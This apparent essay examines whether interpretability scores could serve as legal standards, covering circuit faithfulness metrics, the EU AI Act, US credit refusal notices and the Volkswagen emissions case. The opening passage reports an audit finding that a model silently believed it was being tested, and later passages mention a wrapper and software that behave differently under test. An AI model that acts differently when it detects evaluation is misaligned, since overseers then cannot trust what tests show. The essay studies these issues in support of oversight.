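The tools that translate a model's activity into text would need different scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training directly rewards accurate rebuilding but not faithful descriptions. The completeness formula can't be applied to these descriptions because they don't identify a set of parts for an inspector to disable. A law requiring a minimum circuit completeness for frontier models would make developers produce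 circuit maps, which two of the leading research teams no longer prioritize.

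## Whether two laboratories would get the same circuit score

If a law required a bank to submit a circuit map of its loan model, the bank's laboratory and the inspector's might test the same circuit and get different scores. If each laboratory had to find the circuit itself, they might also find different circuits. Researchers have measured both kinds of disagreement on small language models.

### Six choices in one test

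The circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped for choosing between two names recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested it with other settings. They list six choices that a tester has to make in any ablation test of a circuit:

| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons | Attention heads |
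| What to disable | A part's whole output, one connection, or a full path from input to output | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input | Average |
| Word positions | All of them, or only those the map leaves out | Only those the map leaves out |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to an altered one | Remove |
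| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The published map lists connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads, which left some unlisted connections active. When Miller and colleagues disabled the unlisted connections themselves, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's does. This is a problem for the published result because disabling individual connections is the version of the test that best matches the map. Scores tended to fall when replacement values came from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when the test covered every word position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output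 favoured the wrong name.

Even an instruction such as "replace with the average" can be carried out in different ways. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily with the number of sentences.

The replacement value mattered even more for a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a larger model, that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit got 0% of answers right when the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport, and far more right when they were averages. Averages mostly remove information, and a model without that information would still get about a third of the answers right by guessing. Values from another athlete also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the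 0% doesn't refute them. In a loan test, values from an approved application would likewise push the circuit towards approval more than average values would.

### Two ways to average

Two laboratories that agreed on all six choices could still report different scores from identical measurements. Suppose they test a circuit on two prompts and record the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one:

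| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's margin | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit's margin | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit's margin ÷ model's margin | 75% | 150% | 112.5% |

One laboratory divides the average margins, 2.25 by 2.5, and reports 90%. The other averages the two percentages, 75% and 150%, and reports 112.5%. If the minimum score is 95%, the circuit fails at the first laboratory and passes at the second. A third laboratory might average the sizes of the errors, 25% and 50%, so that they can't cancel out, and report an error of 37.5%.

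Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues calculated the average of ratios for the same circuit and got substantially higher scores. The average of ratios is very sensitive to prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer. If the model's margin on prompt 2 were 0.01 and the circuit's were still 1.5, that prompt would score 15,000%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

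They concluded that the names circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider such variation largely harmless. In their experiments, extreme scores usually came from dividing by a number close to zero, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They therefore recommend the ratio of averages, which gives those prompts less weight.

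The ratio of averages is sensible for comparing circuits, but it suits a refused applicant less well. If the model's margin for refusal is 4, a circuit whose margin is off by 0.5 still refuses her, but if the model's margin is 0.3, the same error could lead the circuit to approve her. The ratio gives little weight to such close decisions, where small errors matter most. A law could avoid this problem by requiring a count of how often the circuit and the model reach the same decision, although this would ignore the size of their margins.

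### Searching for the circuit twice

A laboratory that has to find the circuit itself would usually run an automated search. A common kind scores each connection by how far the output changes when the connection's value comes from an altered input, then keeps those with the largest average scores. Calculating exact scores takes two runs of the model per connection for each input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by one count, so 1,000 sentences would take about 65 million runs. Most researchers use faster estimates based on gradients.

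Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result depends on the inputs. They created 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing examples at random from the original dataset, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They ran the search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard overlap:

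J = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one of them

Two identical circuits have an overlap of 1, and two with nothing in common have an overlap of 0. If each circuit has 25 connections and they share 18, the overlap is 18 ÷ 32, or 0.56. The mean overlap in the experiment was 0.561, averaged over these models and tasks:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
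|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Choosing a later year | Not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Matching a verb to its noun | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overlap of 1.00 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because most of the circuits in GPT-2 small had only one connection when Méloux and colleagues compared search settings on that task. Without the 1.00, the mean overlap would be 0.50.

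Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the later-year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the search found 10 connections with one combination of settings and 28 with another, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits scored almost the same, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs. On the names task, one circuit had nine connections and the median circuit for all the settings had six. They shared only one connection, which gives an overlap of 0.071.

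The same comparison supports Miller and colleagues' point about scores. Two searches on the names task found the same six connections, but the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 69% of inputs in one case and 82% in the other. The searches used different replacement values and combined scores differently, but only the replacement value could affect a finished circuit's score.

These figures don't transfer directly to a bank's model. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer, the three tasks follow simple rules, and all the searches used one family of methods. Many of the Llama circuits were also poor. A circuit whose output differs from the model's on 69% of inputs would fail any sensible faithfulness test, so its instability is weak evidence about circuits that would pass. The names circuits in GPT-2 small are better evidence, because they differed from the model on only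 11% of inputs and their overlap was still just 0.67.

The Jaccard overlap can also exaggerate a disagreement. One of the lowest values in the study, 0.016, came from comparing a circuit of seven connections with one of 448 that contained all seven. When Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets instead of resampling the original, the mean overlap rose to 0.79. Two laboratories that each collected their own data might therefore agree more closely than the bootstrapped circuits did.

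### Several circuits that fit

More data and better estimates could remove some of this variation, but there may still be more than one circuit to find. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several circuits could reproduce a model's behaviour without error. Even a single circuit allowed more than one valid interpretation of what its parts computed. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that several answers fit the evidence equally well and more evidence of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

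Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. Méloux and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that limited data and rough estimates can also make the results vary.

The difference matters when a law requires a bank to submit "the" circuit behind a refusal. If missed payments and the postcode could each produce the refusal, as in the earlier example, the bank could submit a circuit for missed payments alone and truthfully report perfect faithfulness. Both circuits would be equally faithful, so an inspector who found the postcode circuit would need a completeness test to show what the bank had left out.

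The inputs can also determine which circuit a search finds. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Sentences built on the same template tended to use similar circuits. But the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, the researchers used a circuit found on one sentence to process another. The full model had given the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but the circuit gave it 22 points less.

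Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a single circuit that covers the countless ways people can phrase a task. Méloux and colleagues got a more reassuring result from paraphrasing, with a mean overlap of 0.80, perhaps because each of their circuits averaged over a whole dataset, which may hide differences between individual sentences. A loan application with fixed fields leaves less room for rephrasing than ordinary text, so the problem would be more serious for a model that reads applicants' letters or bank statements.

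### Stability as a second score

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report a circuit's stability as well as its faithfulness. They tentatively suggest requiring a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. In their bootstrap experiments, only the verb circuit in GPT-2 small would have met this threshold. A law that adopted it could reject circuits with dozens of connections while accepting one that was stable mainly because it was tiny.

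A stability score is also easy to game. As Wu and colleagues note, a search that always returned the same circuit, whatever the task, would have perfect overlap. A stability requirement therefore needs a faithfulness requirement beside it, but improving one score can worsen the other. A bank could make its circuit more stable by dropping every part that appears in only some searches, even if those parts influenced some applicants' refusals.

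Wu and colleagues try to reduce the variation at its source with a search method called CEAP. Like the standard method, EAP-IG, it changes an altered input into the original in small steps and measures how strongly the output responds to each connection at every step. EAP-IG averages those responses and multiplies the average by the total change in the connection's value, whereas CEAP multiplies each response by the change in value during that step and adds up the results.

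For example, suppose a connection's value rises by 1 in the first step and 3 in the second. The output responds at a rate of 2 in the first step and doesn't respond in the second.

- EAP-IG gives an average response of 1 × a total change of 4 = 4.
- CEAP gives (2 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 2, which is how much the output actually changed.

Wu and colleagues prove that, when a model's output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP ranks them by their true effects, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong. They tested both methods on four models by drawing four samples of 1,000 examples for each task and comparing the circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they weren't consistently more faithful. For a regulator, this improves repeatability but doesn't settle which of several equally faithful circuits a bank should submit.

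*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes another approach that can be added to any search method. It repeats the search on random subsets of the data and mathematically guarantees that the circuit it returns is stable. Because this guarantee is based on varying the data, two laboratories that used different replacement values could still disagree.

An inspector could also use the variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one. They collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, using many settings. Of the 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. A bank could submit a similar count for its own model. If a part that reads postcodes appeared in 40 of 100 searches, the inspector would know to investigate it, even if the bank's preferred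 circuit left it out.

### What a fixed protocol settles

The simplest way to get two laboratories to agree is to prescribe every setting. If they run the same code on the same model, circuit and inputs, their scores should match apart from rounding. Researchers already do something similar with shared benchmarks such as *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which covers four tasks and five models and has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables a model uses.

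In a 2025 competition based on this benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports notable gains, some from combining methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, for instance, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores that different methods gave each connection, or took the highest or lowest. Such gains are comparable because the benchmark tests every method in the same way. But two methods could get similar scores with different circuits, and a different replacement value could change the ranking.

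Miller and colleagues show how much a fixed protocol can achieve. They studied two tiny networks compiled from written programs, on which three search methods had failed to recover the full circuits in the answer key in an earlier study. The answer key was based on setting disabled connections to zero, while the searches used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues made the two consistent, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

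In one of these networks, the dispute was over a connection that carries the position of each character in the input. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, and by that test the circuit doesn't need the connection. It does need the connection if the test is to set the value to zero, because that destroys the position information. Both results are correct, but the two methods test different things. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task.

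A bank could exploit the same effect. Suppose it tested its circuit only on applicants from one postcode and took the replacement values from that group too. The part of the model that processes postcodes would have the same value every time, so replacing that value would change nothing. The bank could leave that part out of the circuit without lowering the circuit's score. A regulator would therefore have to choose the comparison applicants herself and make sure they differed in every legally relevant feature.

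Some of the settings needn't be arbitrary. The test should disable connections if the map lists connections, and it should be run at particular word positions if the map specifies them. Other settings can be chosen to fit the legal question. If a refused applicant wants to know what distinguished her from people the bank approved, the replacement values should come from approved applications.

Other settings, such as how many applications to average over, have no clearly correct value. A law could set these by convention so that the laboratories would agree, but a pass might then depend as much on the convention as on the circuit. One safeguard would be to require the circuit to pass under every setting that the legal question does not determine. The names circuit, which Miller and colleagues call the most studied circuit in a language model, might well fail this requirement, since its scores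 ranged from below 0% to well above 100%.

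## From legal wording to a formula

Before two laboratories can follow the same protocol, someone has to decide what the law requires them to measure. The EU's AI Act entitles some people to "clear and meaningful explanations", and US credit rules require accurate reasons for a refusal. Neither sets an interpretability score. A regulator who wanted one would have to translate the legal wording into a formula, and many formulas fit that wording.

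### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 86 covers decisions that a firm or public body bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a credit-scoring model. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can obtain an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

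A deletion score could test at most the second half of this. A bank might tell an applicant that its model only advises loan officers, when in fact the officers approve whatever the model approves. That misdescribes the system's role, but no experiment on the model would reveal it.

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) summarises Article 13 as requiring high-risk systems to let their users interpret the output appropriately. The user here is the bank, so a simulatability test for Article 13 would need loan officers as participants, while one for Article 86 would need applicants.

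The two articles also have different start dates. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. Article 86 kept the August 2026 date. The postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, as the amended text on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page shows, and Article 86 is in the remedies section of another chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows.

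On paper, a refused applicant in the EU has therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but two other provisions may leave it with little effect for now. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in a postponed section. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a bank, for any loan model it uses today, from Article 86 and everything else in the Act except its bans on certain practices. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital explaining it is mostly about giving providers time to adapt their products.

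Dhaini and colleagues interviewed eight people in Europe who work on AI, compliance or policy. One complained that the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Others expected firms to adopt superficial explanations to satisfy vague requirements. The sample is small (the researchers contacted 50 people), and only one participant is listed as a legal expert, so the interviews are better evidence of confusion in industry than of what a court would accept.

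Consumer groups want official guidelines to fill some of the gaps. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, proposes requiring deployers to offer explanations without being asked. People could then file complaints against those that did not. Whoever handled the complaints would need a way to tell a meaningful explanation from an empty one.

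### Accurate reasons under US credit law

US law is more specific about content. Since 1976, amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have required lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons". Regulation B implements that duty, and its official interpretation explains how lenders should meet it. Shanklin and colleagues set out the main points:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".
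- If the lender uses a scoring system, it can cite only factors that the system scored, and it cannot leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- No single method of choosing the reasons is compulsory. The interpretation gives two examples, which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. One uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

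A notice can therefore fail by citing something the model did not score or by omitting a principal reason. This resembles the two limits suggested earlier for written explanations, which would have to include at least a minimum share of the words that mattered and at most a maximum share of those that did not. But the official interpretation doesn't define "principal" numerically.

These duties remain in force despite recent changes in policy. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance confirming that the duties apply in full to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. A 2026 rule removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy with discriminatory effects, but kept the notice requirement.

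### Where a number could enter the law

In the EU, a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard prepared at the Commission's request, could set a pass mark without any change to the Act. A firm that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The EU cited delays in preparing these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The presumption can cover Article 13 but not Article 86, so a standard would not determine what explanation a bank owes a refused applicant.

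The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and methods that can meet different groups' explainability objectives. The specification could help a bank choose a method, but it doesn't set a pass mark for inspectors to use.

In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. The bill shows how legislators use numbers for things they can count, though it covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and would not help a refused borrower. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more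 than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Neither these definitions nor the bill's licensing rules for outside verifiers include an interpretability score. An organisation that wants a licence would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and a Commerce Department official would decide whether they were adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. One verifier could propose a circuit score and another could propose something else, and their results would not be comparable.

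Under the bill, the official would also review the thresholds for computing power and money at least every two years and could raise them. An interpretability threshold would probably need more frequent review, since a new simulator alone can change which explanations pass.

### A notice that omits the most useful reasons

Regulation B is specific enough to show what happens when a lender turns legal wording into a formula. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice, and the bank later applied for a patent. Shanklin and colleagues analysed the procedure as a case study.

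The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, to divide the difference between their risk scores among the factors. Starting from the reference profile, it switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch raises the risk score. It averages each factor's increases over every possible order, and the factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

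In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency, meaning late or missed payments, adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. (The scale is the log-odds of default, on which the separate effects add up.)

The short history adds nothing if it comes before the card use in the order, and 4 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the short history gets an average of 2, and so does the card use. The four values are then 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, which add up to the full difference of 9.5. A notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

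But correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, because the penalty applies only when both problems are present. Correcting the delinquency alone would lower it by only 3. Suppose the applicant needs a reduction of 3.5 to get the loan, and the card-use figure in her credit file is wrong. Fixing that error would get her approved, but the notice gives her no reason to look for it.

The scores from earlier sections give conflicting results for this notice. The table applies them to the risk score, and "corrected" means replaced with the reference value. The figures in the middle two rows stay the same if card use is swapped for short history.

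| Reasons in the notice | Total Shapley value | Comprehensiveness: fall when the named factors are corrected (higher is better) | Sufficiency: fall when the other factors are corrected (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Card use and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Card use and inquiries | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Card use and short history | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

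Comprehensiveness favours a notice that names card use and delinquency. The Shapley procedure and sufficiency both favour the one that leaves card use out.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that the procedure is equivalent to maximising a faithfulness score. For a notice N with k reasons, the score is

faithfulness(N) = correlation between s(x) − s(x with D corrected) and |N ∩ D| ÷ k

Here s is the risk score, x is the application, and D is a randomly drawn group of factors. The last term is the share of the notice's reasons that belong to D. The formula gives a high score if correcting more of the named factors tends to go with a larger fall in risk. Each group has a fixed probability of being drawn. With four factors, this probability is 1/11 for each group of one or three and 1/22 for each pair.

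On this formula, the notice naming delinquency and inquiries scores 0.69, and the one naming card use and delinquency scores 0.60. With a pass mark of 0.65, only the first would pass, even though it hides the mistake and the second reveals it. A bank that chose its reasons with this procedure would always get the highest available score, because the procedure and the test rank notices in the same way.

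### What Regulation B settles

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting does justify the choice of which applicant to use for comparison. A refusal notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, so the reference should be someone it would approve. One of the two official examples uses applicants at or just above the passing score. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and comparing them with a barely successful applicant shows this better than comparing them with an excellent one. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a barely successful applicant as the reference, but Nair and colleagues' own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

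This is a good argument, though the regulation doesn't make the choice compulsory. The other official example uses the average of all applicants, and the two can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for card use:

| Comparison group | Average for history | Average for card use | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | 25 | 45 | Card use, by 15 |
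| All applicants | 50 | 50 | History, by 30 |

A bank could name either factor first and cite an official example in support. A regulator that wanted two laboratories to agree would have to rule out one option.

The wording more firmly rules out infidelity, which tests whether attributions predict the size of each change in the model's output. A lender need not explain how a factor affected the result, so the notice lists factors without giving effect sizes to test.

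### What it leaves open

The main unsettled question is how to treat factors that act together. Dividing the 4 points between short history and card use avoids counting the same penalty twice. Dividing them makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the score, but Regulation B doesn't require that reading. The regulation's educational purpose instead supports naming the factors whose correction would help the applicant most.

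Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work either. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if *either* the history was short or the card use was heavy. An applicant with both problems would gain nothing by correcting only one, so this method would give both a value of zero and rank them last. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against relying on the Shapley ranking without further argument, but they do not propose a replacement rule or say how the test should judge each response and combine the results.

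A seemingly minor choice, how to group factors, could change the notice just as much. If the bank treated short history and card use as one factor, the combined factor would get the full 4 points and go to the top of the list, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Nair and colleagues' procedure leaves this grouping to the bank, which could use it to keep an awkward reason out of the notice.

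The omission also depends on the number of reasons, since a notice with four would name every factor in the example. The official interpretation doesn't set a number, but it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If a model used 20 factors, a bank following that advice would still leave most of them out, so a formula has to specify both the ranking and the cut-off.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

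*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, published in April 2026 by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, takes a more general approach. It calculates a "compliance score" between 0 and 1 for each of ten widely used explanation methods under several articles of the Act.

One of the three researchers, a legal expert, first translated the articles into seven properties. Under Article 86, for example, an explanation must include only features that influenced the output, leave out only irrelevant ones, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to manipulation is partly required. The researchers then rated each method on each property from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited"). ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers reviewed them against published studies and changed every one.

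The formula has three steps:

1. Give each property a weight of 1 if the article makes it mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable, or 0.5 if it is partly required.
2. Divide the ratings by 5 and take a weighted average within each of three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity.
3. Average the categories that the article covers.

A filter first removes methods that give the wrong kind of explanation. Article 86 calls for explanations of individual decisions after they are made, so a method that describes only a model's general behaviour gets no score.

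SHAP's score under Article 86, for example, is 0.80, the average of its scores for faithfulness (1.0, from two ratings of 5), robustness (0.8, from two ratings of 4) and shortness (0.6, from one rating of 3). The other leading methods are Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule; RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules; and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with a feature.

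| Part of the Act | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

The averages hide some failures. Anchors comes second under Article 86 even though it rates only 1 for stability, which the framework treats as mandatory, because its top rating for shortness raises the average. And since ratings are divided by 5, a property the method doesn't exhibit at all still earns 0.2. A court would probably not excuse a breach of one mandatory requirement because the bank did well on another.

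The rankings stayed the same when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not report a similar check on the ratings, which matter more. Under Article 86, three methods tie for third place at 0.667, only 0.011 behind Anchors in second. Rating any one of them one point higher for shortness would move it into second place.

Some ratings also seem higher than the experiments support. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, yet Slack and colleagues could usually hide a model's reliance on race from SHAP. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul note that SHAP's top marks for faithfulness apply to exact values, and faster estimates can be less faithful.

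The larger limitation is that the score is assigned to a type of method. Every bank that uses SHAP gets 0.80 under Article 86, whatever its model does and whichever reference data it chooses, even if it has hidden test-detection software. The score also covers only the method's full output. In the credit example, a Shapley split gives short history and card use positive values, but the bank omits them when it cuts the list to two. SHAP's rating would not help an inspector examining that notice.

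The researchers present the scores as a guide to choosing promising methods and plan to test whether the scores are useful in real deployments. The framework's list of properties may be more useful to a regulator than its scores, because the list separates requirements that the Act's wording combines.

### Standard metrics or definitions first

Seth and Sankarapu think the law needs standard metrics. Without them, they argue, auditors have nothing to measure an explanation against, so any explanation is acceptable and explanations could become a regulatory formality. Agreed metrics would let auditors judge the quality of a firm's explanations and let the firm show that it complies. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explicit standards for similar reasons.

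Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the objections that medical imaging and financial auditing need different tests, and that experts may notice things a metric misses. They therefore favour using core benchmarks for properties such as fidelity and robustness in every sector, with each sector adding its own metrics and some human judgement. They also want metrics whose results nobody can influence by adjusting the settings. The deletion and circuit scores fall far short of this, because both depend heavily on the choice of replacement values.

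In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, because current explanation methods do not address well-defined problems and researchers don't evaluate them against specific criteria for a correct explanation. The group, most of whom work at Germany's national measurement institute, want researchers to define each problem formally before designing a method for it. Different uses would then have different definitions of correctness, and researchers could derive objective metrics from those.

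*Position* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on surveys of the literature and of researchers and practitioners. It notes that even feature-based explanations, one of the most familiar kinds, have no agreed formal definition. It recommends that anyone proposing a method specify what the method explains and to whom, though not necessarily in purely mathematical terms.

Both camps want objective metrics that suit the use, so they disagree mainly about what to do first. The credit notice example supports Haufe and colleagues' position. A standard based on the Shapley formula could be precise, repeatable and checkable by an inspector in seconds, but a notice that hides the most useful correction would still pass. Wider adoption would only spread that choice of formula to more banks.

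But a regulator could define one claim for one kind of notice, as Regulation B partly does already, without waiting for the whole field to agree on what an explanation is. *Position* gives counterfactual explanations as an example of a concrete objective, because they identify the smallest change that would alter a decision. For the applicant who needs a reduction of 3.5, the only single changes that would work are lower card use and a longer credit history, the two factors the Shapley notice left out.

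That definition would make some notices more useful, but it would not replace "principal reasons". Delinquency added 3 to the applicant's score, and a notice that listed only the smallest changes would omit it. The definition also does not always give a single answer, because many different changes can get the same applicant a loan, as Bordt and colleagues found. A standard would have to specify how to compare different kinds of changes, such as whether paying off a card is a smaller change than waiting two years for a longer credit history.

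## Lessons from numeric tests in emissions, aviation software and hiring law

Regulators have relied on imperfect numbers before. US and European rules limit car exhaust emissions, aviation authorities accept a standard that measures how thoroughly developers test their software, and US hiring guidelines compare employers' selection rates for different groups. Each number has had a problem that an interpretability score could share. Volkswagen cheated on the emissions test, researchers dispute whether the software measure predicts how many faults testers find, and the hiring ratio is unstable when few people apply.

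### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and manufacturers must certify that their cars meet federal limits, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. In the laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern makes results comparable between cars, but it also lets software recognise the test. The official violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the signals that Volkswagen's software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. (On rollers, a car speeds up and slows down while its steering wheel barely moves.)

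From 2008, Volkswagen sold about 482,000 cars in the United States with software that turned the emissions controls fully on when the signals matched the test. In normal driving the software reduced the controls' effect, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. An independent analysis led regulators to the software, according to *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, a news report by the trade association NACS. The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built also works differently when it detects a test.

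EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for such software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. The EU went further and, since September 2017, has also required new car models to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. Traffic, hills and weather make a road test harder for software to recognise, but also harder to repeat. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, then lowered the multiple to 1.43 to allow only for the uncertainty of the instruments.

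Cars can be tested on the road because they produce exhaust in ordinary use. Deletion scores have no equivalent road test, since real applicants don't submit forms with their missed payments blanked out. The nearest equivalent would be pairs of real applications that differ in one or two features, like those Mayne and colleagues used, because the model couldn't distinguish them from its ordinary inputs.

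### Coverage tests for aviation software

DO-178C is a standard for aviation software from the industry body RTCA. At its highest level, which applies to software whose failure could cause a crash, it requires complete structural coverage. Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised, in one of three main ways:

- **Statement coverage** is the share of instructions that the tests run.
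- **Decision coverage** is the share of branches they take, such as both the "yes" and the "no" side of a check.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose an aircraft allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. Four tests achieve full MC/DC:

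| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

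Two laboratories that run the same tests on the same code should calculate the same coverage, so the measure is highly reproducible. Its validity is less certain, because these four tests would still give full coverage of the wrong rule if the designers should have required both weight *and* spinning. DO-178C partly addresses this by making developers derive their tests from written requirements, and coverage then shows which code those tests missed.

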